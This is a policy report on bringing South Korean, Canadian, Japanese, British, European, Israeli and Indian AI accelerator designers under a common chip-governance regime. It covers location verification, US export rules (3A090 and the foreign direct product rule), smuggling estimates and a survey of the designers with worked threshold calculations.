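# Bringing AI chip designers in allied and third countries under a common hardware governance regime

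## What the rules would require and why foreign chip designers matter

An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for training or running AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries. Smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions, and in response lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules requiring AI chips to carry, or come with, mechanisms that let an authority check where the chips are or what their owners do with them. This report calls such a set of rules a hardware governance regime. Most of the proposals focus on Nvidia and a few other American vendors. But companies in South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Israel and India also design accelerators, and a rule drafted for American vendors does not necessarily cover them.

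### From design file to data centre

The company that designs an accelerator and sells it under its own name usually does not manufacture it. Its engineers design the circuit with specialised software, much of it from American firms such as Cadence Design Systems. They send the finished layout as a file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs (Taiwan's TSMC is the largest). The foundry builds the circuit on silicon wafers, using machines from a few toolmakers, including Applied Materials of California. The wafers are then cut into chips, which are tested and packaged. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from a separate supplier, often a South Korean one.

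A designer with no office in the United States can therefore still depend on American software and machines to get its chip designed and made. US authorities already police exports of both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of writing and enforcing export rules for civilian and dual-use goods. As Fortune (2026) reported, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026 for illegally shipping equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million to BIS and the Justice Department.

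Selling the chip involves nearly as many parties as making it. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some customers buy directly from the designer, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or from resellers supplied by a handful of large distributors. The resellers are small, numerous and spread across the world. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these transactions creates an opportunity for smuggling, and that manufacture outside the United States makes diversion much harder for American law enforcement to detect. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under present US rules, neither Nvidia nor a server builder is legally responsible for what a reseller does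 later, unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

### Audits, attestations and timed signals

The bills before the US Congress call a control of this kind a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 text of one of those bills, under which the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these options. Press accounts of "tracking chips" are a little misleading, since an auditor checking serial numbers on site could satisfy the mandate.

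Such a visit is effective but expensive, and a determined smuggler can deceive the inspectors. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already sent to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald, who recount the case, suggest some cheaper variants. An auditor can direct a live video tour of the racks, or BIS can name a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy. The owner can also sign an attestation that the chips are where they should be, which costs almost nothing but is only as reliable as the signer. The bill's version is a certification by "a U.S.-headquartered entity, or its subsidiaries" in secure control of the chips, as quoted in CAIS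 Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page advocating for the bill.

Timed signals can be used to check a chip's location. A modern accelerator holds a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal must go out and back, a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further; the CAIS Action Fund puts the achievable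 precision at about 50 miles.

Response time shows only the maximum distance between a chip and a landmark server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved, because congestion or an indirect route can also cause delays. Faking a fast reply is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald mention that it could be done by using private high-speed fibre links to cut the travel time or by controlling a landmark server. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply, so diversion in transit goes undetected until the chip fails to report from its expected location.

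Timed signals still compare well with the alternatives. CSET's researchers looked at five types of checks and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to be useful. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that Nvidia made it compulsory on 30 November 2026 for non-US cloud firms that rent out its hardware.

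Stronger features would limit what a chip can do. Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman and former physicist who co-leads the House bill, at first wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from booting at all, according to Reuters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another option, in which a chip determines its own location and restricts its operation in forbidden areas. Other proposals would cap how chips connect to one another, or require several parties to sign before a large training run can start. The most far-reaching option is a FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant secure processor attached to the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a strong form of FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because an authority could govern the chip remotely wherever it was. The current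 US bill includes none of these features, and its text disclaims any requirement for a kill switch or geofencing.

These controls differ in how much they need the designer's cooperation. An auditor with access to the building and a record of what should be there can count serial numbers without it. Timed signals, however, require someone to put keys into the chips, write the firmware and run the landmark servers, and Avellar and Grunewald assign all of these jobs to the chip companies. A customs service would struggle to add the function later to a chip whose designer had declined to help.

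### Export, reexport, transfer

The bill would apply to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", terms it borrows from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export, in the ordinary case, as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

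A foundry in Taiwan might make an accelerator that a server builder then ships from there to a data centre in Malaysia, which later transfers it to another Malaysian company. If the chip is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the shipment is a reexport and the later handover is an in-country transfer, even though the chip has never been in the United States. If the chip is not subject to the EAR, they impose no obligation on either step.

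"Subject to the EAR" means that BIS has jurisdiction over the item. This covers everything physically in the United States and all US-origin goods, wherever they are. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value. The threshold is generally 25%, but it is 10% for a few embargoed countries, and for certain items any amount is enough. Finally, it covers some foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product. This last provision, the foreign direct product rule, is the most likely to cover a chip from Seoul or Bristol.

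An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, because a licence is required only where another part of the regulations demands one. BIS warns readers not to confuse jurisdiction with a licence requirement. Complying with US law also does not excuse a company from its own country's law, or vice versa. A foreign designer within the EAR's reach may therefore have two sets of duties, and the regulations offer it no relief if the two conflict.

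### How many chips go astray

Estimates of smuggling did much to prompt the proposals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, which it called an extrapolation from known cases (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026, covers the period to the end of 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The median number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many of the smuggled chips were newer and more powerful than the H100.

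Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. The rest of the estimated total is inference about undetected cases, and Epoch AI acknowledges that authorities and journalists may have detected anywhere between 10% and 80% of the total. The two estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent, because Epoch borrowed part of the think tank's model. In separate customs data, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this gap as a likely trace of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but by 2 December 2026 he had conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips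 ended up in China, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

Smuggling is only one of the ways Chinese companies get AI computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents over the internet would pass every location check.

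Every chip model that Epoch AI names in its table of diversion cases is an Nvidia product. These estimates therefore support controls on Nvidia's chips, but they are not evidence that anyone is smuggling Korean or British ones. The argument for binding foreign designers has to rest on how buyers, smugglers and vendors would respond if only American chips were controlled.

### The coverage problem

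If a mandate binds only American vendors, buyers who fear surveillance or plan to resell to China can look for accelerators without the controls. American vendors also bear a cost that their rivals do not.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, says tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the concern: if foreign governments come to distrust tracked chips, they may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund replies that tracking would open markets that would otherwise stay closed, because without verification, Washington's other means of stopping diversion is to refuse shipments to risky regions altogether. That is a fair answer if the buyer must choose between a tracked American chip and no American chip, but it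 is much weaker if the buyer can get an adequate untracked accelerator from a third country. How many sales would shift to those untracked chips depends on how good they are, and for which tasks.

The direct cost looks modest, at least for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. But these costs are largely fixed, so they would burden a small foreign designer far more than Nvidia unless several designers shared a network. Spread over a million chips, $2.5 million is $2.50 per chip; over 10,000 chips, it is $250. Extending the mandate abroad would end the unfairness of binding only US designers, but it could put small foreign designers at a disadvantage that their home governments will notice.

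Covering allied designers would also leave Huawei and other Chinese designers outside the regime, but it would remove the nearest substitutes, which come from countries whose governments Washington can plausibly persuade or pressure.

### Three ways to bind a foreign designer

The United States can apply its own law abroad, through the foreign direct product rule or a new statute, without the approval of foreign parliaments. Enforcing that law still requires foreign help. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that tracing chips held by foreign companies is practical without formal cooperation between governments, since it takes access to company records and perhaps inspections in other countries.

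The designer's own government can legislate instead. It has inspectors and courts, and the company is registered in its jurisdiction. But it would be burdening a firm that it may well be subsidising.

A group of governments can instead agree on common requirements and each enact them at home. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states that between them produce all the latest AI chips jointly require security features, possibly including location verification. Members would no longer fear being the only one to act, but each would still have to enforce the requirements against its own companies.

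These arrangements will last only if designers and governments have an incentive to maintain them. A designer that resents American jurisdiction has a reason to replace American software and tools when it can. A government that sees only drawbacks can pass a law but not fund the inspectorate, or sign an agreement and enforce it slowly, and other governments would struggle to prove either.

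## Identifying the designers to be bound

Only a handful of AI chip firms in allied and third countries have supplied data-centre accelerators to customers. The best documented are FuriosaAI and Rebellions in South Korea, and Tenstorrent, which is split between Canada and the United States. Many other firms make processors for cameras and cars, or general-purpose processors that work beside accelerators, and several have a design but no chip on sale.

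Designers state a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, written as TFLOPS for floating-point numbers and TOPS for integers. The figure means little without the length of the numbers in bits, because a chip typically runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Datasheets give theoretical peaks, which real workloads seldom reach.

### South Korea

FuriosaAI, a Seoul company that took its first investment in 2017, has the clearest production record. Its current chip, RNGD, is meant for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. FuriosaAI rates the chip at 512 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and equips it with 48 gigabytes of fast memory. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process, and mass production began in January 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026) reports that the company plans to ship 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than 40,000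 in 2027, and that its customers are Samsung SDS, LG Group and the Korean AI developer Upstage. IFA Berlin's exhibitor profile, *FuriosaAI*, gives a much higher figure of over 100,000 units across the two years. The lower figure is broken down by year and is the safer basis for estimates.

FuriosaAI raised $620 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $2.9 billion, four times its valuation in the previous round, as Chen (2026) reported in *FuriosaAI raises US$620 million, quadruples valuation to challenge Nvidia*. It is developing a 2-nanometre successor with the American chip company Broadcom.

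Rebellions sells a much more powerful chip than RNGD, the Rebel100. *Rebel100™ brochure v1.6 EN* (2025) lists 2,048 TFLOPS at 8 bits, 144 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 600 watts, against 180 watts for RNGD. On paper, the Rebel100 is level with Nvidia's H200, which has about 1,980 TFLOPS at 8 bits and the same memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. According to Tom's Hardware, the Rebel100 consists of four identical dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, and Samsung both manufactures the dies and assembles the package.

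Rebellions merged in December 2024 with Sapeon, the chip affiliate of the telecoms operator SK Telecom, and Samsung Electronics also backs the company. Rebellions' chief executive, Sunghyun Park, said in July 2026 that it had begun to earn real revenue and planned to list its shares in South Korea in the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese news report *三星电子支持的韩国AI芯片创企Rebellions计划明年在韩IPO* (界面, 2026).

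Samsung belongs on the list mainly as a supplier. It makes other companies' chips, sells them memory and invests in them. It worked with the internet company Naver on its own inference chip, Mach-1, but the partnership broke down before the chip reached the market. DeepX, another Korean designer, makes 25-TOPS processors for robots and cameras.

### Canada

Tenstorrent, run by the veteran chip architect Jim Keller, has raised more money than either Korean firm. Rojas (2026) reported in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips* that the company raised $1.5 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion in December 2024, and will use the money to deploy its Galaxy servers at scale. The company rated the two Blackhole cards it launched in April 2025 at 664 and 774 TFLOPS in an 8-bit format. TSMC makes the Blackhole chip on a 6-nanometre process.

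Taalas, a Toronto start-up, announced its first chip in February 2026. The chip has a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuitry. It runs that model very fast but cannot run any other or train a new one, so a rule about the misuse of general computing power fits it badly. A third Toronto designer, Untether AI, closed in June 2025, and AMD hired its engineers.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

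Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designs the MN-Core series of chips, initially for its own supercomputers. It rates the MN-Core 2 at 393 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and in 2024 it chose Samsung's 2-nanometre process for a later chip. A designer that is its own main customer raises fewer smuggling concerns because few of its chips pass through resellers, although outside customers can still rent the computing power.

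Fujitsu is a weaker candidate because its next processor, MONAKA, is general-purpose, and the supercomputer it is planning with the Japanese research institute RIKEN will pair a Fujitsu processor with Nvidia accelerators. Japan's largest stake in accelerator design is abroad, through the investment group SoftBank, which bought Graphcore of Bristol in July 2024 and owns about 90% of Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in most of the world's phones. Arm mainly licenses designs to other companies, so it usually has no accelerator of its own to track.

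Graphcore's best-documented products predate the purchase. The 2022 Bow processor reaches 350 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and customers used earlier Graphcore systems to train models as well as run them. Two younger British companies, Fractile and Olix, are designing inference chips that move less data between memory and processor. Both companies matter to a regime because a designer can add keys and secure firmware far more cheaply before finishing a chip than afterwards.

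### Continental Europe, Israel and India

Among European designers, the French firm VSORA has announced the most ambitious specification, 3,200 TFLOPS at 8 bits for its Jotunn8 inference chip. Openchip in Barcelona and Euclyd in Eindhoven are also designing data-centre accelerators. SiPearl, often listed with these firms, makes a general-purpose processor for European supercomputers. Axelera, also in Eindhoven, sells accelerators mainly for settings outside data centres, such as shops, factories and cameras.

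Israel's most powerful accelerators come from Intel, an American company that bought Habana Labs in 2019. Intel's Gaudi 3 reaches 1,835 TFLOPS at 8 bits. Among the independent Israeli companies, NextSilicon makes the Maverick-2, an accelerator for scientific computing whose customers include Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Hailo makes small chips for devices, including an add-on for the Raspberry Pi hobby computer. NeuReality's first chip manages the flow of data to other companies' accelerators, so a rule that covers only accelerators would miss it.

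In India, the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) designs general-purpose processors. The private company Krutrim said in August 2024 that it would have an AI chip, Bodhi 1, by 2026. India matters more for its engineers, many of whom design chips for foreign companies. Graphcore, for instance, announced a large engineering campus in Bengaluru in October 2025.

| Designer | Headquarters (owner) | Product | Stated peak speed | Foundry and process | Main use |
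|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | Seoul | RNGD | 512 TFLOPS, 8-bit | TSMC, 5 nm | Data-centre inference |
| Rebellions | Seongnam, South Korea | Rebel100 | 2,048 TFLOPS, 8-bit | Samsung, 4 nm | Data-centre inference |
| Tenstorrent | Toronto and Santa Clara | Blackhole | 664–774 TFLOPS, 8-bit | TSMC, 6 nm | Training and inference |
| Taalas | Toronto | HC1 | One built-in model | TSMC, 6 nm | Data-centre inference |
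| Preferred Networks | Tokyo | MN-Core 2 | 393 TFLOPS, 16-bit | TSMC | Own and rented clusters |
| Graphcore | Bristol (SoftBank, Japan) | Bow | 350 TFLOPS, 16-bit | TSMC, 7 nm | Training and inference |
| VSORA | Near Paris | Jotunn8 | 3,200 TFLOPS, 8-bit | TSMC, 5 nm | Data-centre inference |
| Axelera | Eindhoven | Metis | 214 TOPS, 8-bit | TSMC, 12 nm | Devices and small servers |
| Habana Labs | Israel (Intel, US) | Gaudi 3 | 1,835 TFLOPS, 8-bit | TSMC, 5 nm | Training and inference |
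| NextSilicon | Israel | Maverick-2 | Varies with the program | TSMC, 5 nm | Scientific computing |
| Hailo | Tel Aviv | Hailo-8 | 26 TOPS, 8-bit | TSMC, 16 nm | Devices |

TSMC makes ten of these eleven chips and Samsung makes the other. A government checking the inventory could therefore start with the two companies' order books.

### Working the 3A090 test

The United States already has a technical definition of an advanced AI chip, and a common regime could borrow it. Entry 3A090 in the US control list defines such chips mainly by two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP). For a chip that performs *R* trillion operations per second on numbers *b* bits long,

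TPP = *R* × *b*.

The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area, but every chip in the table has those. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data, which vendors often advertise, don't count toward TPP.

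The entry's text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has an upper tier and a lower one. A chip falls in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It falls in the lower tier, 3A090.b, in either of these cases:

- its TPP is at least 2,400 but under 4,800, and its density is at least 1.6 but under 5.92;
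- its TPP is at least 1,600, and its density is at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed a worldwide licence requirement, which it had never enforced, for upper-tier chips (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster lists no new performance thresholds among the changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS still measures chips by total processing performance (TPP).

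RNGD narrowly qualifies for the upper tier. Its TPP at 8 bits is 512 × 8 = 4,096, and the 16-bit and 4-bit speeds in FuriosaAI's specification, 256 and 1,024, give the same result. That is under 4,800, so its tier depends on its performance density. FuriosaAI gives the die area as 653 square millimetres, so the density is 4,096 ÷ 653, or about 6.3, which is above the limit of 5.92.

FuriosaAI's chip is only narrowly in the upper tier. The same design would drop to the lower tier on a die of 692 square millimetres or at a speed about 6% lower. To leave 3A090 altogether, FuriosaAI would have to cut the speed of the existing die roughly in half, to a TPP below about 2,090. Neither branch of the lower tier would then apply, because the density would be under 3.2 and the TPP under 2,400.

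There is no such doubt about the Rebel100, whose TPP of 16,384 (2,048 × 8) is more than three times the upper threshold. Tom's Hardware reports that each of its four dies measures 320 square millimetres, so the total area is 1,280 and the density is 12.8. The rule adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so the package counts as a whole. Splitting it into separate dies would not take it outside the rule, because each die would have the same TPP as the RNGD on half the area.

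Graphcore's second-generation processor, released in 2020, is an example of a chip in the lower tier. It runs at 250 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers on a die of 823 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 4.9. Two years later Graphcore bonded a power-delivery wafer to essentially the same processor and sold it as Bow. The extra speed raises the TPP to 5,600, which puts Bow in the upper tier.

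Rebellions also makes chips that fall outside the regime. Its ION chip, for high-frequency trading and small devices, reaches 4 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, according to the company-research site Sacra. That gives it a TPP of 64.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel100 | 2,048 × 8 | 16,384 | 1,280 | 12.8 | Upper (3A090.a) |
| RNGD | 512 × 8 | 4,096 | 653 | 6.3 | Upper (3A090.a) |
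| Graphcore, 2020 | 250 × 16 | 4,000 | 823 | 4.9 | Lower (3A090.b) |
| ION | 4 × 16 | 64 | – | – | Outside |

The same company can thus have one chip far above the threshold and another far below it. Rebellions' older data-centre chip, ATOM, also falls below it. Sacra lists ATOM at 32 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 512. Even if its 8-bit speed were four times as high, its TPP would be only 1,024. A regime that borrows the US definition would have to attach its duties to products and hold designers responsible for those that qualify.

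Meeting the definition shows how Washington would rank a foreign chip if it had jurisdiction, but doesn't bring the chip under US jurisdiction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licences for China for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200. The Rebel100, with a TPP of 16,384 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is also within these limits. VSORA's Jotunn8, with a TPP of 25,600, would exceed them if the finished chip matches the announcement.

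### Data centres and devices

The numerical thresholds alone would cover some chips that nobody would build a large cluster from. Axelera's Metis, at 214 TOPS, has a TPP of 1,712. Unless its die is larger than 289 square millimetres, which would be big for a chip of this kind, it also meets the density threshold for the upper tier. However, 3A090 excludes Metis because it does not apply to chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

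The exclusion makes a company's sales literature part of the legal test. FuriosaAI advertises RNGD for air-cooled data centres, so it can't use the exclusion, while Axelera can use it for Metis only as long as it markets the chip for use outside data centres. The exclusion also has a performance ceiling, which device chips are starting to reach. In October 2025, Axelera announced a successor to Metis called Europa, rated at 629 TOPS. If that figure is for 8-bit operations, Europa has a TPP of 5,032 and falls within 3A090 whatever its purpose, although US law has licence exceptions for such cases. Hailo's 26-TOPS chip, with a TPP of 208, is far below the ceiling.

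TPP does not distinguish data-centre chips suited to training from those suited only to inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the speed of the chips themselves. The Rebel100's brochure lists two standard PCIe connections, which together carry about 256 gigabytes per second counting both directions, compared with 900 for the H200's dedicated links. Tenstorrent builds Ethernet ports into its chips so that they can connect directly to one another. This makes its hardware a more likely base for a training cluster than the Rebel100, even though one of its Blackhole chips has well under half the Rebel100's TPP.

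Inference clusters still warrant control because they run large fleets of agents and laboratories use them to generate training data. But a regime that mainly aims to detect large training runs would prioritize Tenstorrent, Graphcore and Habana, while one that aims to deny China computing power of any kind would start with the designers that have the largest shipments.

### Scale beside Nvidia

All of these companies still ship little compared with Nvidia, whose revenue was about $216 billion in the financial year to January 2026. FuriosaAI and Tenstorrent raised a combined $2.1 billion in October 2026, which equals less than four days of that revenue. Their combined valuation of $9.1 billion equals a little over two weeks of it.

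The gap in computing power is just as wide. RNGD has about a quarter of the TPP of an H100 (15,832), so the 20,000 cards FuriosaAI plans for 2026 would match about 5,200 H100s, under 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Even the 100,000 units in the exhibitor profile would match only about 26,000 H100s.

These totals could still rise quickly, because the type of chip matters as much as the number. Twenty thousand Rebel100s would equal almost 21,000 H100s. FuriosaAI also plans to double its shipments in 2027, and its next chip will presumably be faster. Both firms still have to compete with far larger customers for foundry capacity and fast memory, which will limit how much demand they could meet if buyers turned away from tracked Nvidia chips.

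A small supplier can still equip a cluster large enough to worry regulators. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. About 730 Rebel100s or 2,930 RNGD cards would reach that level, and FuriosaAI's 2026 output alone could reach it almost seven times over. Exempting designers below some share of the world market would therefore let through enough chips for several clusters that the United States already considers significant. An exemption based on quantity per customer would do less damage.

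### Which country a designer belongs to

Graphcore is based in Bristol and owned by SoftBank, which is based in Tokyo. A British statute could bind Graphcore as a British company, and Japan could put pressure on SoftBank, but Graphcore would count as Japanese under a treaty that classified designers by ultimate owner. SoftBank also bought Ampere, a California designer of server processors, in 2025. It therefore has chip designers in two countries besides Japan, and could in principle move a project from one country to another if their rules differed.

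Habana's engineers are in Israel, but Intel sells their Gaudi chips under its own name, so the designer is American under this report's definition. A rule for US vendors would cover Gaudi without Israel's help, provided the rule depended on the seller's nationality rather than where engineers designed the chips.

Tenstorrent is harder to assign to a country. It started in Toronto and has at different times listed Toronto and Santa Clara, California, as its headquarters. In June 2026, Shilov's *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (2026) relayed a report that Qualcomm was considering buying the company for $8 billion to $10 billion. TechNews' *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent* (2026) reported in July that Keller had publicly denied it. Yet accounts of the October funding round, including Dina's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (2026), say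 it followed takeover talks. Radar Digital's *Tenstorrent raises US$ 1.5 billion and reaches US$ 6.2 billion* (2026) names both Intel and Qualcomm. Some discussions probably took place, but no sale followed. Had either company bought Tenstorrent, Canada would have lost its only well-funded maker of general-purpose AI accelerators, and a US mandate would have covered the firm automatically.

FuriosaAI faced a similar choice in March 2025, when it turned down an $800 million acquisition offer from Meta. The board's decision kept the best-documented Korean accelerator under Korean ownership. Because the list has so few firms, each such decision changes which designers a government would bring into an agreement.

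Ownership can also link an allied designer to China. In 2017 Canyon Bridge, an investment fund backed by Chinese state money, bought Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses graphics and AI designs to chipmakers. Judged by its headquarters alone, Imagination is an allied firm. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which designers foundries may trust, it considers the headquarters of both the company and its ultimate parent. Designers must submit a request to join its approved list, according to an April notice (BIS, 2026). The list would give other governments a ready-made, though incomplete, register of who designs advanced chips and who owns them.

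## Testing whether US export law already reaches a foreign-designed chip

A data-centre accelerator designed in South Korea and made on a modern production line is almost certainly subject to the EAR already, wherever its designer sells it. But a sale from one Korean company to another usually does not need a US licence, and the present rules do not require the designer to build in a security feature.

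### Product, production and destination

The EAR contain several foreign direct product rules, each for different goods or buyers. The one for AI chips is section 734.9(h). Under BIS's text, a chip made outside the United States is subject to the EAR if it meets three tests, which cover what it is, how it was made and where it is going.

The product test is the simplest. The item must fall under 3A090, 4A090 (computers that contain such chips), or one of several related entries for goods that the list already controls for another reason, such as encryption. RNGD and the Rebel100 pass on their published specifications, but Hailo's 26-TOPS chip does not.

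A chip can pass the production test in two ways. First, it may be the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 27 entries in the control list. Those entries include 3D991, which covers much of the chip-design software that American vendors sell. Second, the chip may come from a plant that is the direct product of US-origin technology or software in those entries, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American-designed etching machine or tester can therefore be enough, even if it was built in Malaysia.

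The second way does not depend on what the designer does. A company in Seoul could write all its own design software and still fall under the rule because of the machines its foundry uses, and it may not know which machines those are. BIS provides a model certificate that a supplier can use to confirm that an item would be subject to the EAR, but using it is optional and does not complete the buyer's checks.

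The destination test was once the main limit on the rule. It now requires that someone have "knowledge" that the chip is "destined to any location worldwide", so it no longer excludes any chip.

### From one buyer to the whole world

In 2020 BIS aimed a new foreign direct product rule at a single buyer, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Foreign-made goods became subject to the EAR if they were made with US technology or tools and Huawei or a listed affiliate was a party to the sale or would use them in its own products. In February 2022 BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) moved this rule and related ones into section 734.9, to make clear that they determine which goods are subject to the EAR. It put the licence requirements for listed companies in a different part of the regulations.

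The rule for AI chips followed on 7 October 2022 and applied to a country, China, instead of a named company. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lowered the performance thresholds and extended the licence requirement to three country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes, including the one on China). BIS later explained that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries, shell companies and data centres abroad to get chips they could not import. From 17 November 2023 a licence was therefore also required for any buyer that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, regardless of the buyer's location.

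In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended BIS's jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips to every destination. It also required a licence for upper-tier chips to every destination, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. Before the rule, a chip that a Korean company designed, made and sold at home was outside the EAR. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

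The announcement did not amend the regulation, whose text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters did not know which parts still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into its own worldwide licence requirement, so some companies asked whether the older control had lapsed along with the newer one. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS answered that it had not. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Korea had needed a licence since November 2023 and still did. BIS added that, until further notice, bona fide data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance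 as a response to industry confusion.

The interim final rule of November 2026 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and ended the worldwide licence requirement, but BIS kept the worldwide destination scope of section 734.9(h). Morrison Foerster calls this combination "a major development". Because US jurisdiction remains worldwide, the law has not returned to its 2024 position, and BIS can impose a new requirement on a Korean chip in Korea without first having to claim authority over it.

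The same rule added two licence requirements that matter to foreign designers. One covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The other is the data-centre control, with its 12-million-TPP threshold. It applies in any country, and to access by any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. A data centre that supplied that much before the rule's publication has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

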